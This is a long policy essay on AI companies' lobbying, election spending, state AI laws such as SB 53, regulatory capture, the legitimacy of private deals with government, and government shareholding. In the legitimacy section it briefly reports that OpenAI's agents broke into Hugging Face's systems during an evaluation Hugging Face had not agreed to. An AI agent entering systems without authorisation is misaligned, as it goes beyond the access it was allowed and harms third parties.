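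The agencies had received 13,698 comments. The researchers dropped those shorter than two pages, near-identical letters from mass campaigns, and files they could not read, which left 2,664. They used a language model to pull out every source a comment cited, after checking its work against about a hundred comments they had marked by hand. They then compared how much each kind of commenter cited, adjusting for comment length.

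A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. Comments of the same length from universities cited 2.4 times as many, those from civil society groups 2.3 times, those from government bodies 2.2 times, and those from trade associations 1.7 times. Only private individuals cited fewer sources than businesses. Businesses mostly cited websites, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did.

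This is good evidence against the idea that companies overwhelm officials with research in public comments, but weaker evidence about information overload in general. Tran and colleagues removed reports and other papers that commenters attached, and a company that wanted to overload an agency might well use attachments to do it. Adjusting for length also removes any advantage a company gets from writing more. A frontier AI company's most valuable information concerns its own unreleased models, which it can describe to officials in a meeting without citing anything.

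Trade associations also complicate the result, because they often represent the same businesses and cited more than three times as many legal sources as individual companies did. A company may leave the detailed argument to its association and send a short letter in support. Across all types of organisation, 38 accounted for 55% of self-citations, and only ten of those 38 were businesses.

Tran and colleagues did not measure whether any comment changed a rule, because many of the proposals had not led to one. The research they cite on other subjects is mixed. Studies by the political scientist Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules. Alexander Love's 2026 analysis of 854 federal rules found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

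### Lobbying and election money in 2026

Lobbying spending is easier to measure than its influence on AI rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, 61% more than in the same months of 2025, according to POGO. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta spent $5.9 million in the July to September quarter, the most of any large technology company.

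The newer AI companies are catching up with the older ones in lobbying spending. Anthropic spent $3.53 million in the first half of the year, nearly three times its earlier level, and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, nearly double its earlier level. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, both normal for them. The figures come from a Financial Times count that the Norwegian technology site digi.no summarised in *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

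These are small sums for such companies. At the latest rate, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia would together spend $30 million a year, less than 0.004% of what investors thought OpenAI alone was worth in March. So we can infer little from the growth in lobbying about how much the companies think they have at stake. We also can't learn from the disclosures what they asked for, because a company must list the bills and subjects its lobbyists worked on, but not whether it supported them.

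Election spending is much larger, and its purpose is clearer. AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to industry-linked political groups before the November midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Much of the money went to super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

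The AI super PACs belong to two networks with different aims. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national set of AI rules that would override state laws. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First on condition that it not spend the money on elections, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the network.

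Public First, which supports AI regulation, outspent its rival in the most expensive election race. An AI safety campaigner quoted by POGO was therefore wrong, at least about the elections, to complain that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". But both networks depend on money from people who own or run AI companies, and no comparable fund supports voters who want, say, to ban new frontier models altogether.

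The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, by Sledge's count. Their spending then slowed sharply as anger about data centres and jobs grew, and by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Across the election cycle, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker cited by Stan.

Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. Sledge's sources think the companies chose safe seats because they had realised how unpopular they were. That may be right, though donors also traditionally support likely winners to gain access to them afterwards. The most the network spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".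 Most Republicans either network backed in close races also lost, which may have had as much to do with their party as with AI. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### The fight over state AI laws

Leading the Future mainly wants pre-emption from Congress, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. In May 2025, before the network existed, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a form of pre-emption, a ten-year ban on states enforcing most AI laws. Several large technology companies lobbied for the ban, while Amodei publicly opposed it as too blunt. Governors and attorneys general from both parties objected, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

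Leading the Future launched the following month with about $100 million. Its supporters in Congress tried to attach pre-emption to the annual defence bill, and failed again in December. Trump then signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal broadband money from states with burdensome ones. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the industry still needed Congress. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pass a national law.

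The states kept legislating in the meantime. In December 2025 New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Alex Bores, a state assembly member who helped write the act, was running for Congress in New York City. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that super PACs backed by OpenAI's president and Andreessen's firm aimed to block state AI rules and punish the legislators behind them, and Bores was the obvious target.

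According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge puts the combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. In June Bores came second in the Democratic primary. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

Leading the Future may not have caused the defeat, since Bores had nearly twice as much outside money in support as against and may have lost for local reasons. The seat did not go to an opponent of regulation, and the result did not repeal the RAISE Act. The network may instead have hoped to deter other legislators. A state legislator in Ohio or Texas who saw $8 million spent against a colleague might decide not to write an AI bill. The election results would not show this effect, and nobody can count bills that legislators never wrote. The two networks' spending may also have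 encouraged legislators by showing that writing an AI law can attract $15 million in support.

In November 2026 Leading the Future was still campaigning for a national law, so its donors had not yet got what they most wanted. There had been no policy capture on this point, only an attempt, and even success might not have counted as capture. Olson's argument that small groups can defeat large ones may explain why the companies tried, but it works best when the public isn't paying attention, and on the day of the midterms voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

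Whether pre-emption would harm the public depends on what replaces the state laws. Suppose each of 50 states required a different annual safety report that cost $200,000 to prepare. OpenAI could easily afford the total of $10 million a year, but that expense could ruin a company with 30 employees. One good national law would save that money and could protect people in every state. The 2025 ban, however, would have removed state rules without adding federal ones. Wei and colleagues list weak federal rules that displace state ones as a possible outcome of capture, and a ban with no replacement would be the extreme version.

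### The charge that safety rules protect large companies

In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying on social media to an essay about the dangers of advanced AI by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder. Sacks blamed Anthropic for much of the new state regulation, which he said was hurting startups. He had come to the White House from venture capital and had professional ties to the kind of company he was defending, but his argument still deserves an answer.

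A compliance cost that a large company hardly notices can drive a small one out of business, so the large company may be glad to pay it. An analysis by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls this "raising their rivals' costs" and notes that established companies can then charge more or win more customers.

Campaigners can help AI companies without intending to. Economists call such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists", after American bans on Sunday alcohol sales, which preachers supported on principle and bootleggers for profit. According to the R Street Institute, sincere safety groups teach lawmakers to see a new technology mainly as a source of harm, and industry lobbyists then shape the resulting rules in their own favor.

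The philosopher Thomas Metcalf argued in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) that AI is especially prone to regulatory capture. In Dickinson's summary, the reasons are that the technology changes quickly, companies know far more than regulators, and a few companies control most of the resources. These are good reasons to expect companies to have influence, but we can't tell from them which way the companies will push. An official who depends on a company's expertise can be talked into a rule that is too weak as easily as one that is too strict for startups.

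Businesses other than AI companies might also want to shape AI rules. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a central AI regulator would attract lawyers, doctors, media companies and others whose work AI threatens. For instance, a rule that makes it hard to offer medical advice by chatbot might protect patients or doctors' incomes. Opponents of regulation who look only for Anthropic's influence would miss the influence of these other groups.

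### The charge that safety language prevents binding rules

Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that frontier AI companies use the science of AI safety to steer governments towards voluntary standards that the companies control. Their main example is evaluations, which are tests of whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help to build a weapon.

In their own safety policies, the companies present these tests as rigorous enough to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. But when legislators propose to write such decisions into law, the companies say that the science is too young. OpenAI described it as "nascent" in a 2023 submission to the US government, and Anthropic wrote in 2024 that its immaturity was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Governments and universities then work on improving the tests, partly with the companies' money,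 and that work makes the voluntary system look more respectable. Yew and Judge compare this to backburning, in which firefighters burn a strip of land so that an approaching fire has no fuel.

They don't claim that the tests are useless or that the companies are insincere. Both descriptions could be true, since a test might be good enough to warn a developer that a model needs more study, yet too unreliable for a court to base a fine on. A bad test written into law might also be hard to remove. So the companies' statements alone can't establish that they are using safety to avoid regulation. Their actions when a legislature proposed a binding rule that required fairly little are better evidence.

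California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to regulate advanced AI models, in 2024. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* describes the bill as basic documentation and review requirements for a very narrow class of advanced models, and says that large parts of the industry fought it with all their might. The AI Now Institute is a critic of the industry, and its description understates how strict the bill was. SB 1047 also required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, though it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

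Most of the largest companies opposed strict rules that could have been a good barrier to newcomers. Their opposition fits Yew and Judge's argument better than the view that large companies generally want strict rules for that purpose. Anthropic's partial support doesn't fit either view very well, although Sacks could reply that he had accused only Anthropic.

### What the two charges predict about SB 53

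A year later, California passed a milder law, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Because it is an enacted law with an exact text, it is a fairer test of both charges than speeches or campaign donations.

| | If large companies want to burden smaller rivals | If companies want to avoid binding rules | What SB 53 contains |
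|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Low, so that startups must comply | High, so that few companies must comply | Main duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations |
| Exemptions | Few for small companies | Broad, for instance for open models or for companies that sign voluntary codes | Small companies escape the main duties; open models get no general exemption |
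| Compliance costs | High, and the same for everyone | Low, mostly for things that the companies already do | Mainly publishing and following a safety plan, and reporting incidents |

The threshold is hard to reconcile with Sacks's charge. The law does not cover a startup that adapts someone else's model or trains a modest one of its own. A company that trained a very large model but earned less than $500 million would have to publish some basic information and report serious incidents, but would not need a full safety plan. When Amodei answered Sacks a week later, he pointed out that SB 53 exempts smaller companies, and said that Anthropic sells its models to tens of thousands of startups and would gain nothing by harming them. He also said that the company would prefer a national standard to a collection of state ones.

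Sacks's argument is stronger if the rivals are other large companies. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought that big companies like to turn their existing practices into law, so that they pay little extra while competitors must catch up. Anthropic first published a detailed safety policy in 2023 and endorsed SB 53 before it passed. A competitor that had spent less on safety would have more to do to comply. But OpenAI and Google had published similar policies, so the advantage was probably small. The public also seems unlikely to lose if a law makes a careless company take more of the precautions that others already take.

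The second charge is stronger on compliance costs. The developer writes its own safety plan, and the law sets no standard for how safe a model must be. It requires no licence or outside audit. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which is a small sum for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. After SB 1047 failed, the legislature passed a law that mostly requires the largest companies to publish what they were already publishing.

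Yet SB 53 is binding, which addresses Yew and Judge's complaint that a company can drop a voluntary promise whenever it becomes inconvenient. A large developer that breaks its own published plan can be taken to court, and one that rewrites its plan must publish the new version with its reasons within 30 days. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. These duties are modest, but a company that wanted no enforceable rules would have fought them.

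OpenAI tried to narrow the bill before it passed. In August 2025, the company asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or an agreement with the US government's testing centre. Yew and Judge's argument would lead one to expect this kind of exemption. OpenAI argued that overlapping rules waste effort and that national rules would work better than state ones, and a company facing similar questions from several governments does have a fair complaint. The final law accepts federal standards in place of its own only for incident reports.

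Companies have also lobbied to exempt open models from AI rules. Yew and Judge report that Google asked the EU in 2021 to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, and that the final act exempted much of it. An industry coalition that includes Meta and IBM asked for similar exceptions to SB 1047. Such exemptions can help small developers and university researchers, who often depend on models they can download freely. They can also help a very large company that calls its models open, as Meta did despite a dispute over whether they deserved the label. SB 53 avoids this problem by exempting companies based on their size, not how they release their models.

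SB 53's weakness is not proof that AI companies captured the legislature. Industry opposition to SB 1047, the earlier bill, may well have contributed to its veto. Newsom's stated objection was that the bill judged models by their size and cost instead of by how people would use them. That objection may be wrong, but it need not have come from the industry. After the veto, he asked a group of academics for advice, and in June 2025 they recommended transparency as a starting point, which is roughly what the state enacted in SB 53.

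Sacks's wider complaint was about the number of state laws, which one well-drafted statute can't resolve. The threshold could also become a burden later, since a successful startup may pass $500 million in revenue and computing power gets cheaper every year. Starting in 2027, California's technology department must recommend annually whether to update the definitions of who the law covers. Sacks's case would be much stronger if Anthropic then lobbied to include smaller companies without evidence that their models were dangerous, and Yew and Judge's case would be much stronger if the large developers all pressed for a higher threshold.

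## Legitimacy, and whether a bargain can take its place

California's legislators passed SB 53 in a public vote, so critics can read the law, see who supported it and campaign to change it. OpenAI discussed its 5% stake privately with a few officials. Even if such a deal made everyone richer, people could reasonably ask what gave the company and the officials the right to make it. Political philosophers treat this as a question of legitimacy.

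### Two senses of the word

Power is legitimate in the normative sense when its holder has a right to it. The descriptive sense, which comes from the German sociologist Max Weber, requires only that the people under that power believe it is rightful. Weber traced this belief to long tradition, faith in a particular leader or trust in the law, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010). He thought it made a political order more stable than self-interest or habit could.

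Power can be legitimate in one sense but not the other, as when people revere a dictator who took power by fraud or despise a president who won fairly. The political theorist David Beetham proposed a middle position, in which power is legitimate if it can be justified in terms of the beliefs of the people under it. Suppose voters think a company should release a powerful model only after it passes a safety test. They accept a new release because they assume the model passed, when in fact the company bought its approval. By Beetham's definition the release is illegitimate even though the voters accept it, because it violates their own standard.

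Legitimacy is also different from legality, permission and popularity. Legislatures have passed valid laws that denied people the vote. Permission means only that an official has chosen not to block something. When the Commerce Department lifted its export controls on 30 June, Anthropic had permission to restore its models, but that didn't settle whether the department had been entitled to require a licence.

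A policy's popularity shows that people accept it, or would. In June 2026 the polling company Verasight surveyed 1,690 American adults, and 69% supported forcing AI companies to transfer half their stock to a public fund (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). Support fell to 64% when the question named Senator Sanders as a backer (Diamant, 2026, *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry's economic benefits grows*). Even then, 48% of Republicans were in favour (Verasight, 2026). These results are a good reason for Congress to consider Sanders's bill, but they don't authorise anyone to take the shares. They are also weak evidence of what people think about a voluntary 5% gift, which the question didn't describe.

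### Participation, results and process

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf divided democratic legitimacy into two parts, borrowing from Abraham Lincoln's Gettysburg Address. In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (Scharpf, 1998), input legitimacy ("government by the people") means that decisions come from what citizens want, and output legitimacy ("government for the people") means that decisions solve problems citizens share. Neither works well alone, since a majority can vote to rob a minority, and a committee can govern well over people who never chose it.

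Scharpf later argued in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* (2003) that democracies can trade some participation for better results, but that strength in one doesn't fully make up for weakness in the other. He also thought that policies need more justification when more is at stake, so one that threatens people's lives, liberty or property needs more than one that raises welfare without hurting any important interest.

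Vivien Schmidt, who studies European politics, added the process between the vote and the result, which she called "throughput" in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2010). Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, judge it by whether officials answer for their decisions, whether outsiders can see how they decide, and whether the process is inclusive and open to civil society. A good process can't make up for bad results or a lack of public support, but a bad process can cast doubt even on a policy that has good results and public support. If an examiner takes money from a candidate, people won't trust the certificate even if the candidate deserved to pass.

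### The substitution argument

Critics of deals between AI companies and governments often suspect that the deals stand in for something better. Put as an argument, the suspicion runs like this:

1. A company whose products impose large risks on the public, or give it great power over the public, needs public authorisation.
2. A bargain with the executive can secure permission and reduce the pressure on the company.
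3. Such a bargain may lack what authorisation requires: publicity, general rules, a voice for the people affected, and a way to contest or reverse the decision.
4. Once the pressure falls, so does the demand for real authorisation.

If all this is true, a bargain can stand in for legitimacy without making the company legitimate. The company can carry on as though the public had approved, and fewer people ask whether the public did.

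### Whether AI companies need more than the law

A bakery has to obey the law, but it doesn't need voters to authorise its bread. The same is true of most companies, and for good reason, since people would not be very free if they had to win public approval before starting a business. The philosopher Seth Lazar allows for this in *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024). Lazar thinks that all power over other people raises the questions of what it is for, how it is used, and who holds it. But when someone acts within a domain that is properly theirs, the last two questions have trivial answers, because they may use the power however they like and they are the one who holds it.

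The dispute is therefore about whether releasing a frontier model falls within a company's own domain. The risk to outsiders is a good reason to think it doesn't. Hugging Face, for example, had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluation when OpenAI's agents broke in. A customer may accept a company's terms, but customers "lack authority to sign others up" to bear the burdens, as *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) argues about digital services generally. Lazar also holds that AI companies govern their users, because they decide which requests a model will refuse. This second reason seems weaker while users can choose among competing models, but it would be stronger if one company pulled far ahead.

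Cars also endanger people who never bought one, yet the public doesn't vote on each new model. Legislatures set safety standards, and a carmaker that meets them can sell its cars. Public authorisation can therefore take the form of a general law, and a company that obeys such a law may need to do nothing more. But Congress has passed no such law for the release of AI models. The lack of a law is poor evidence that Congress decided to permit these releases, even in a free country that allows what it doesn't forbid, because the danger is new and the administration thought it serious enough to stretch an export rule.

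Lazar and Pascal (2024), in *AGI and Democracy*, want much more than a safety law. They call for a "democratic greenlight" before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define roughly as a system that matches the median human at any cognitive task. They argue that societies could hold back AGI, as they have held back human cloning. Company leaders tend to write as if there were no such decision to make. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) finds that in their public essays they present AGI as historically inevitable and their own firms as indispensable to it.

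Lazar and Pascal are right that building AGI is a choice, but nobody has agreed on when a better model becomes AGI, so it would be hard to say when to hold the vote. The substitution argument doesn't depend on such a vote. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) holds that corporate projects face serious legitimacy problems "after a certain stage of development", which leaves room for a threshold. A model that drafts letters is surely below that threshold, while one whose agents can break into another company's systems is above it on any sensible view.

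### Whether officials can bargain for the voters

A company can bargain for government permission, as Nvidia and AMD did when they agreed to give up part of their revenue in exchange for export licences. A defender of such deals might add that this permission is itself public authorisation, because voters elect a president to act for them, and presidents bargain with foreign governments and military contractors without a vote each time.

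Scharpf's account of European treaties supports the defender up to a point. No negotiator can get exactly what the voters at home want, so reasonable voters can ask only that an agreement leave them better off than they would be without one. But national parliaments ratify those treaties. The test also fails when one side controls what happens if there is no deal. Suppose an official blocks the release of a harmless model, then allows it in return for 5% of the company. The public does better than it would with no deal, since it gets both the model and the shares. But the official created the bad alternative, so the deal should be compared with what the official should have done, which was to allow the release without asking for anything.

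An election also gives officials only the powers that the law attaches to their office. Scharpf notes that even independent central banks and regulators normally work under a statute that states their purpose, and that legislators can overturn what they do. Congress has given the president no general power to license AI models. Voters can punish a president's party for a bad bargain at the next election, but only if they have heard about it. Elected officials may in principle bargain for voters, but that is a weak defence of a secret deal that uses powers Congress never granted.

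### Bargains that include the people affected

Many bargains are legitimate. Prosecutors settle cases with companies under laws that allow it, and judges often review the terms. In countries such as Austria and the Netherlands, unions, employers' associations and governments have negotiated over wages and social policy for decades. Schmidt and Wood mention theorists of "associative democracy", who see including organised groups as a form of democracy in its own right and a corrective to elected representation.

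Workers have representatives in wage talks and can replace them. The terms become public and usually cover a whole industry. People who aren't represented, such as the unemployed, can still lose out, and Schmidt and Wood warn that including too many participants of one kind, such as businesses, can do harm. But when Sam Altman meets a cabinet secretary, only the secretary represents people who might lose their jobs to AI or companies whose systems an AI agent might attack, and the secretary may also want the shares.

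Publishing the terms would help, but it wouldn't be enough. In *Corporations Constitute Intelligence*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) discusses Anthropic's efforts to write principles for its own models and objects that transparency "is not the same as democratic authorization". Anyone can likewise read the promises Anthropic made to the government in July, but the public had no chance to object before the company made them. Inviting comments doesn't solve this either because, as Lazar and Pascal point out, the company still chooses the questions. The company can also ignore the comments, as OpenAI was free to do with those it received on its April policy paper.

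A negotiated bargain could therefore meet every requirement for authorisation if the government published a draft, applied it to every frontier AI company, heard from the people affected and let a court review the result, although the process would then be much like ordinary lawmaking.

### Good results from a bad process

Someone might admit that the talks were closed but argue that results matter more. The philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority gives this view a serious basis. He holds that an authority is justified if people act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by relying on their own judgement. Few people can tell whether a model could help someone attack a power grid. If a classified test can be used to find out, they do well to defer to the result.

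John Simmons, another political philosopher, distinguishes doing good from having the right to rule. A neighbour who lets himself into a house and mends the boiler has done the owner a favour, but he had no right to enter. Simmons thinks that only citizens' actual consent can give a state the right to rule, a standard that almost every existing government would fail. Lazar sets a more achievable standard, authorisation through democratic procedures. His example of power without this authorisation is the Oversight Board that Facebook set up to review its decisions about users' posts. The board often decides reasonably and follows careful procedures, but it has its power only because Facebook chose to create it.

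Lazar allows exceptions for grave and urgent threats. If officials honestly believed in June that foreign intelligence services were about to exploit Anthropic's models, a hasty private letter might be excusable. That excuse gets weaker every month, and an emergency can't explain why the administration was still withholding its finished framework in December. The secrecy also undermines any defence based on good results, because outsiders can't check the results.

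### Whether the pressure falls

The least certain step in the argument is that a bargain reduces the demand for real authorisation. OpenAI and the government had not completed one, so nobody could observe its effect. The offer alone did not calm the public. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in October 2026, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, up six points since the previous December, and only 12% wanted less. Among Democrats, 74% wanted more, as did 61% of Republicans. The regulators people trusted most were independent experts from outside both government and the industry.

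In September, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). But people in both parties distrusted large technology companies, as Millman (2026) reported in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*. State attorneys general were also suing OpenAI, and a deal with the White House would not bind them or the judges hearing their cases.

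The argument can still hold despite this evidence if pressure has to fall only among people who could grant the authorisation. A member of Congress who can tell voters that AI companies pay them a dividend may feel less need to pass a law on model releases. Fannie Mae's charitable foundation won the company local allies in much the same way.

People may also mistake the appearance of public control for actual control. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), Abiri describes research in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang, who found that legal form alone made policies seem more legitimate, even without guaranteed rights or independent courts. This was true even of online censorship, although signs of fair treatment had a larger effect. Abiri warns of "legitimacy-washing", in which a company publishes rules that don't constrain it and holds consultations that change nothing. A public wealth fund with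 a distinguished board and annual reports could improve an AI company's standing in this way while officials kept making decisions about its models in secret. This approach would probably work less well in a democracy, where voters expect a say.

Weber's point about stability suggests another limit. Someone who tolerates AI companies because of a yearly cheque may not believe that the companies are entitled to their power. If the share price halves and the cheque shrinks, that person may stop tolerating them. A bargain can therefore secure temporary tolerance, but the idea that it makes people stop asking for authorisation is so far only a plausible worry.

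### Three hard cases

Imagine that a company secretly gives a public fund $40 billion of its shares, and officials release its new model a month early. The model is safe, no competitor suffers, and every American household eventually receives about $300. The deal still lacks legitimacy. Nobody asked the public, who might have preferred to hold out for $80 billion or to have no partnership with an AI company, and nothing in the arrangement would have stopped the officials from making a terrible deal. But the wrong is small, because the example assumes that everyone gains, and in Scharpf's view harmless policies need less justification. While a real deal stayed secret, nobody could confirm that everyone gained, which is a good reason to forbid all such deals even if a few would be harmless.

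Now suppose that officials publish the same deal and Congress approves it after hearings. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026) reported that Congress might have to be involved anyway, unless the administration could route the shares through a government-affiliated body. Hearings let opponents speak, the vote shows who is responsible, and a later Congress can change the law. This supplies most of what the secret version lacked, provided that legislators vote on both the transfer of shares and the early release. If they approve only the transfer, the early release remains a private favour.

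Congress's approval would not make the deal wise. John Rawls held that political institutions can be legitimate and still unjust, and the same seems true of a deal. A citizen who thought 5% was far too little could still campaign against the deal, but could no longer complain that officials had no right to agree to it. The citizen might also suspect policy capture, since a formal vote doesn't rule out that AI super PACs influenced it.

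In the last case, the government threatens to block all of a company's future models unless it gives up 5% of its shares. The company agrees, and the public loves the deal. Trump's request for a share of the chipmakers' revenue was fairly similar. Thomas Hobbes thought that a promise to obey a threatening power could create a legitimate ruler, but few philosophers now agree. Lazar's 2022 paper holds that consent counts only if the person has a reasonable alternative. A company facing the loss of its whole business doesn't have one, so its agreement adds nothing to the deal's legitimacy.

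Yet governments often threaten people legitimately. Anyone who refuses to pay income tax faces a penalty, and the tax is openly compulsory. It is legitimate because a legislature imposed it under general rules and courts can hear appeals. The power to keep dangerous models off the market does not include the power to raise money. An official who uses it that way is like a building inspector who threatens to condemn a sound house unless the owner gives money to the local school. The inspector has no right to ask for the money, even if the school's parents welcome it.

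Popularity can't make a bargain legitimate, partly because so many policies are popular. The research group CSAIP tested 79 economic policies on 56,000 Americans, and 61 still had more support than opposition after people read arguments against them, according to *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026). The group warns that a popular policy may not be an effective one. A government could hardly adopt all 61, and choosing among them is a legislature's job. If a 5% transfer is as popular as its supporters hope, they can ask Congress to require it of every large AI company, and officials wouldn't need to threaten anyone.

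## Whether a government that owns shares regulates more gently

Even if Congress openly required every large AI company to hand over 5% of its shares, the government would still have an owner-regulator conflict, because it would own part of the companies it regulates. A strict safety rule might protect the public but lower the value of the government's shares, so officials would have a financial reason to weaken the rule or enforce it less.

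The testable claim is that a government treats companies it partly owns more gently than similar companies it doesn't own. If money is the reason, the effect should grow with the size of the shareholding and shrink when the regulator doesn't take orders from the ministers who benefit from the shares.

The claim is hard to test because governments don't choose at random which companies to own shares in. They tend to own essential services and to rescue failing manufacturers, and a regulator might go easy on such companies whoever owned them. The most useful studies compare companies that do the same work under the same law.

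### Telephone companies and the rivals they charged

In the late 1990s the European Union opened national telephone markets to competition. New companies had to pay the former monopoly a fee for every minute their customers spent calling people on its network, so a high fee protected the former monopoly. Under EU law, fees were supposed to reflect costs, and national regulators could intervene to lower them, but many governments still owned much of the former monopoly.

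Edwards and Waverman (2006), in *The Effects of Public Ownership and Regulatory Independence on Regulatory Outcomes*, compared these fees across 15 member states from 1997 to 2003. The fee averaged 1.07 euro cents a minute across 101 observations, each covering one country in one year. State ownership ranged from nothing in Britain to 100% in Luxembourg, and it changed a lot in some countries. Finland's government, for example, owned its whole company in 1998 and 19% of it in 2003. Edwards and Waverman also scored each regulator's formal independence from 0 to 12, giving points for features such as fixed terms for its members and a role for the legislature in appointing them.

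They adjusted for the year and for how many people lived in cities, where networks are cheaper to run. A wholly state-owned company under a regulator of average independence received about 0.38 cents a minute more than a fully private one, a difference equal to roughly 36% of the average fee. One more feature of independence reduced that advantage by 0.34 cents, nearly all of it. A simpler estimation method put the advantage at 0.46 cents, with about two extra features needed to remove it. The regulator's independence made no measurable difference to the fee where the state owned no shares. That result would be expected if governments were protecting their investments, but it is hard to explain if dependent regulators were simply worse at their jobs.

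The 101 observations still provide less evidence than they appear to, because fees often stayed the same from one year to the next and most of the comparison is between countries that differ in many other ways. When Edwards and Waverman used only the data from 1997 and 2003, they got similar but less certain results from 28 observations. An earlier study by Johannes Bauer, based on a single year, also found higher fees under state ownership but no benefit from independent regulators. Formal features can also be a misleading measure of independence. Britain's regulator had a middling score, although most experts considered it the model of independence in Europe.

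These numbers allow only a rough guess about the 5% of OpenAI that the company discussed giving the US government, since few of the governments in the sample had such small holdings and AI companies are not telephone monopolies. If the effect is proportional to ownership, as in the model, a 5% stake would raise the fee by about 0.02 cents under a regulator of average independence, which is less than 2% of the average fee. For the least independent regulator in the sample, the estimates imply that full ownership would raise the fee by about 2.1 cents, so a 5% stake would add about a tenth to the average fee. The second figure may be the better guide, because the officials who restricted AI models in 2026 worked for the president.

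A government that plans to sell its shares has a particular reason to keep their price up. Edwards and Waverman quote a remark attributed to Michael Beesley, an adviser on Britain's telephone reforms, that "privatization is the enemy of liberalization". A public wealth fund that has set a date to sell its AI shares could have the same incentive in the months before the sale.

### Violations and fines under American environmental law

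Telephone fees show what a regulator allowed a company to charge, but not whether it punishes a company that breaks the law. Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, studied punishment using records of more than 4,000 power plants and hospitals under the Clean Air Act, from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act, from 2010 to 2013. About 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the water utilities were publicly owned.

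The public facilities broke the rules more often. After adjustments for size, location and past violations, public power plants and hospitals were about 9% more likely than private ones to be out of compliance with the air-pollution law, and about 20% more likely to be serious violators. Public water utilities committed 14% more health violations than private ones, and 29% more violations of testing and reporting rules.

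The evidence that regulators punish public bodies more gently is weaker, with only one of three comparisons clearly supporting it. Regulators were about 20% less likely to fine a public plant or hospital that had broken the law than a private one. They were also slightly less likely to impose any penalty on these public plants and hospitals, and to take formal action against a public water utility, but both differences were small enough to be due to chance.

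Konisky and Teodoro's explanation is about public budgets and politics, and has little to do with share prices. The manager of a public hospital has to persuade politicians to pay for new equipment, while a private company can often pass the cost on to customers. A fine on a public hospital also takes money from the same public that the regulator is trying to protect. Public bodies have political allies too. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, lost in court when it tried to complete the Tellico Dam in breach of the Endangered Species Act, but then got an exemption from Congress.

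Even with a 5% government stake, OpenAI would differ from a public hospital. Most of the public facilities belonged to local governments, which did not enforce the law, and OpenAI could raise money from investors without a city council vote. But some of the same reluctance might carry over. If the government owned 5% of a company and fined it $1 billion, the public would bear $50 million of the loss through its shares, and a company that paid dividends to every household would also have political support.

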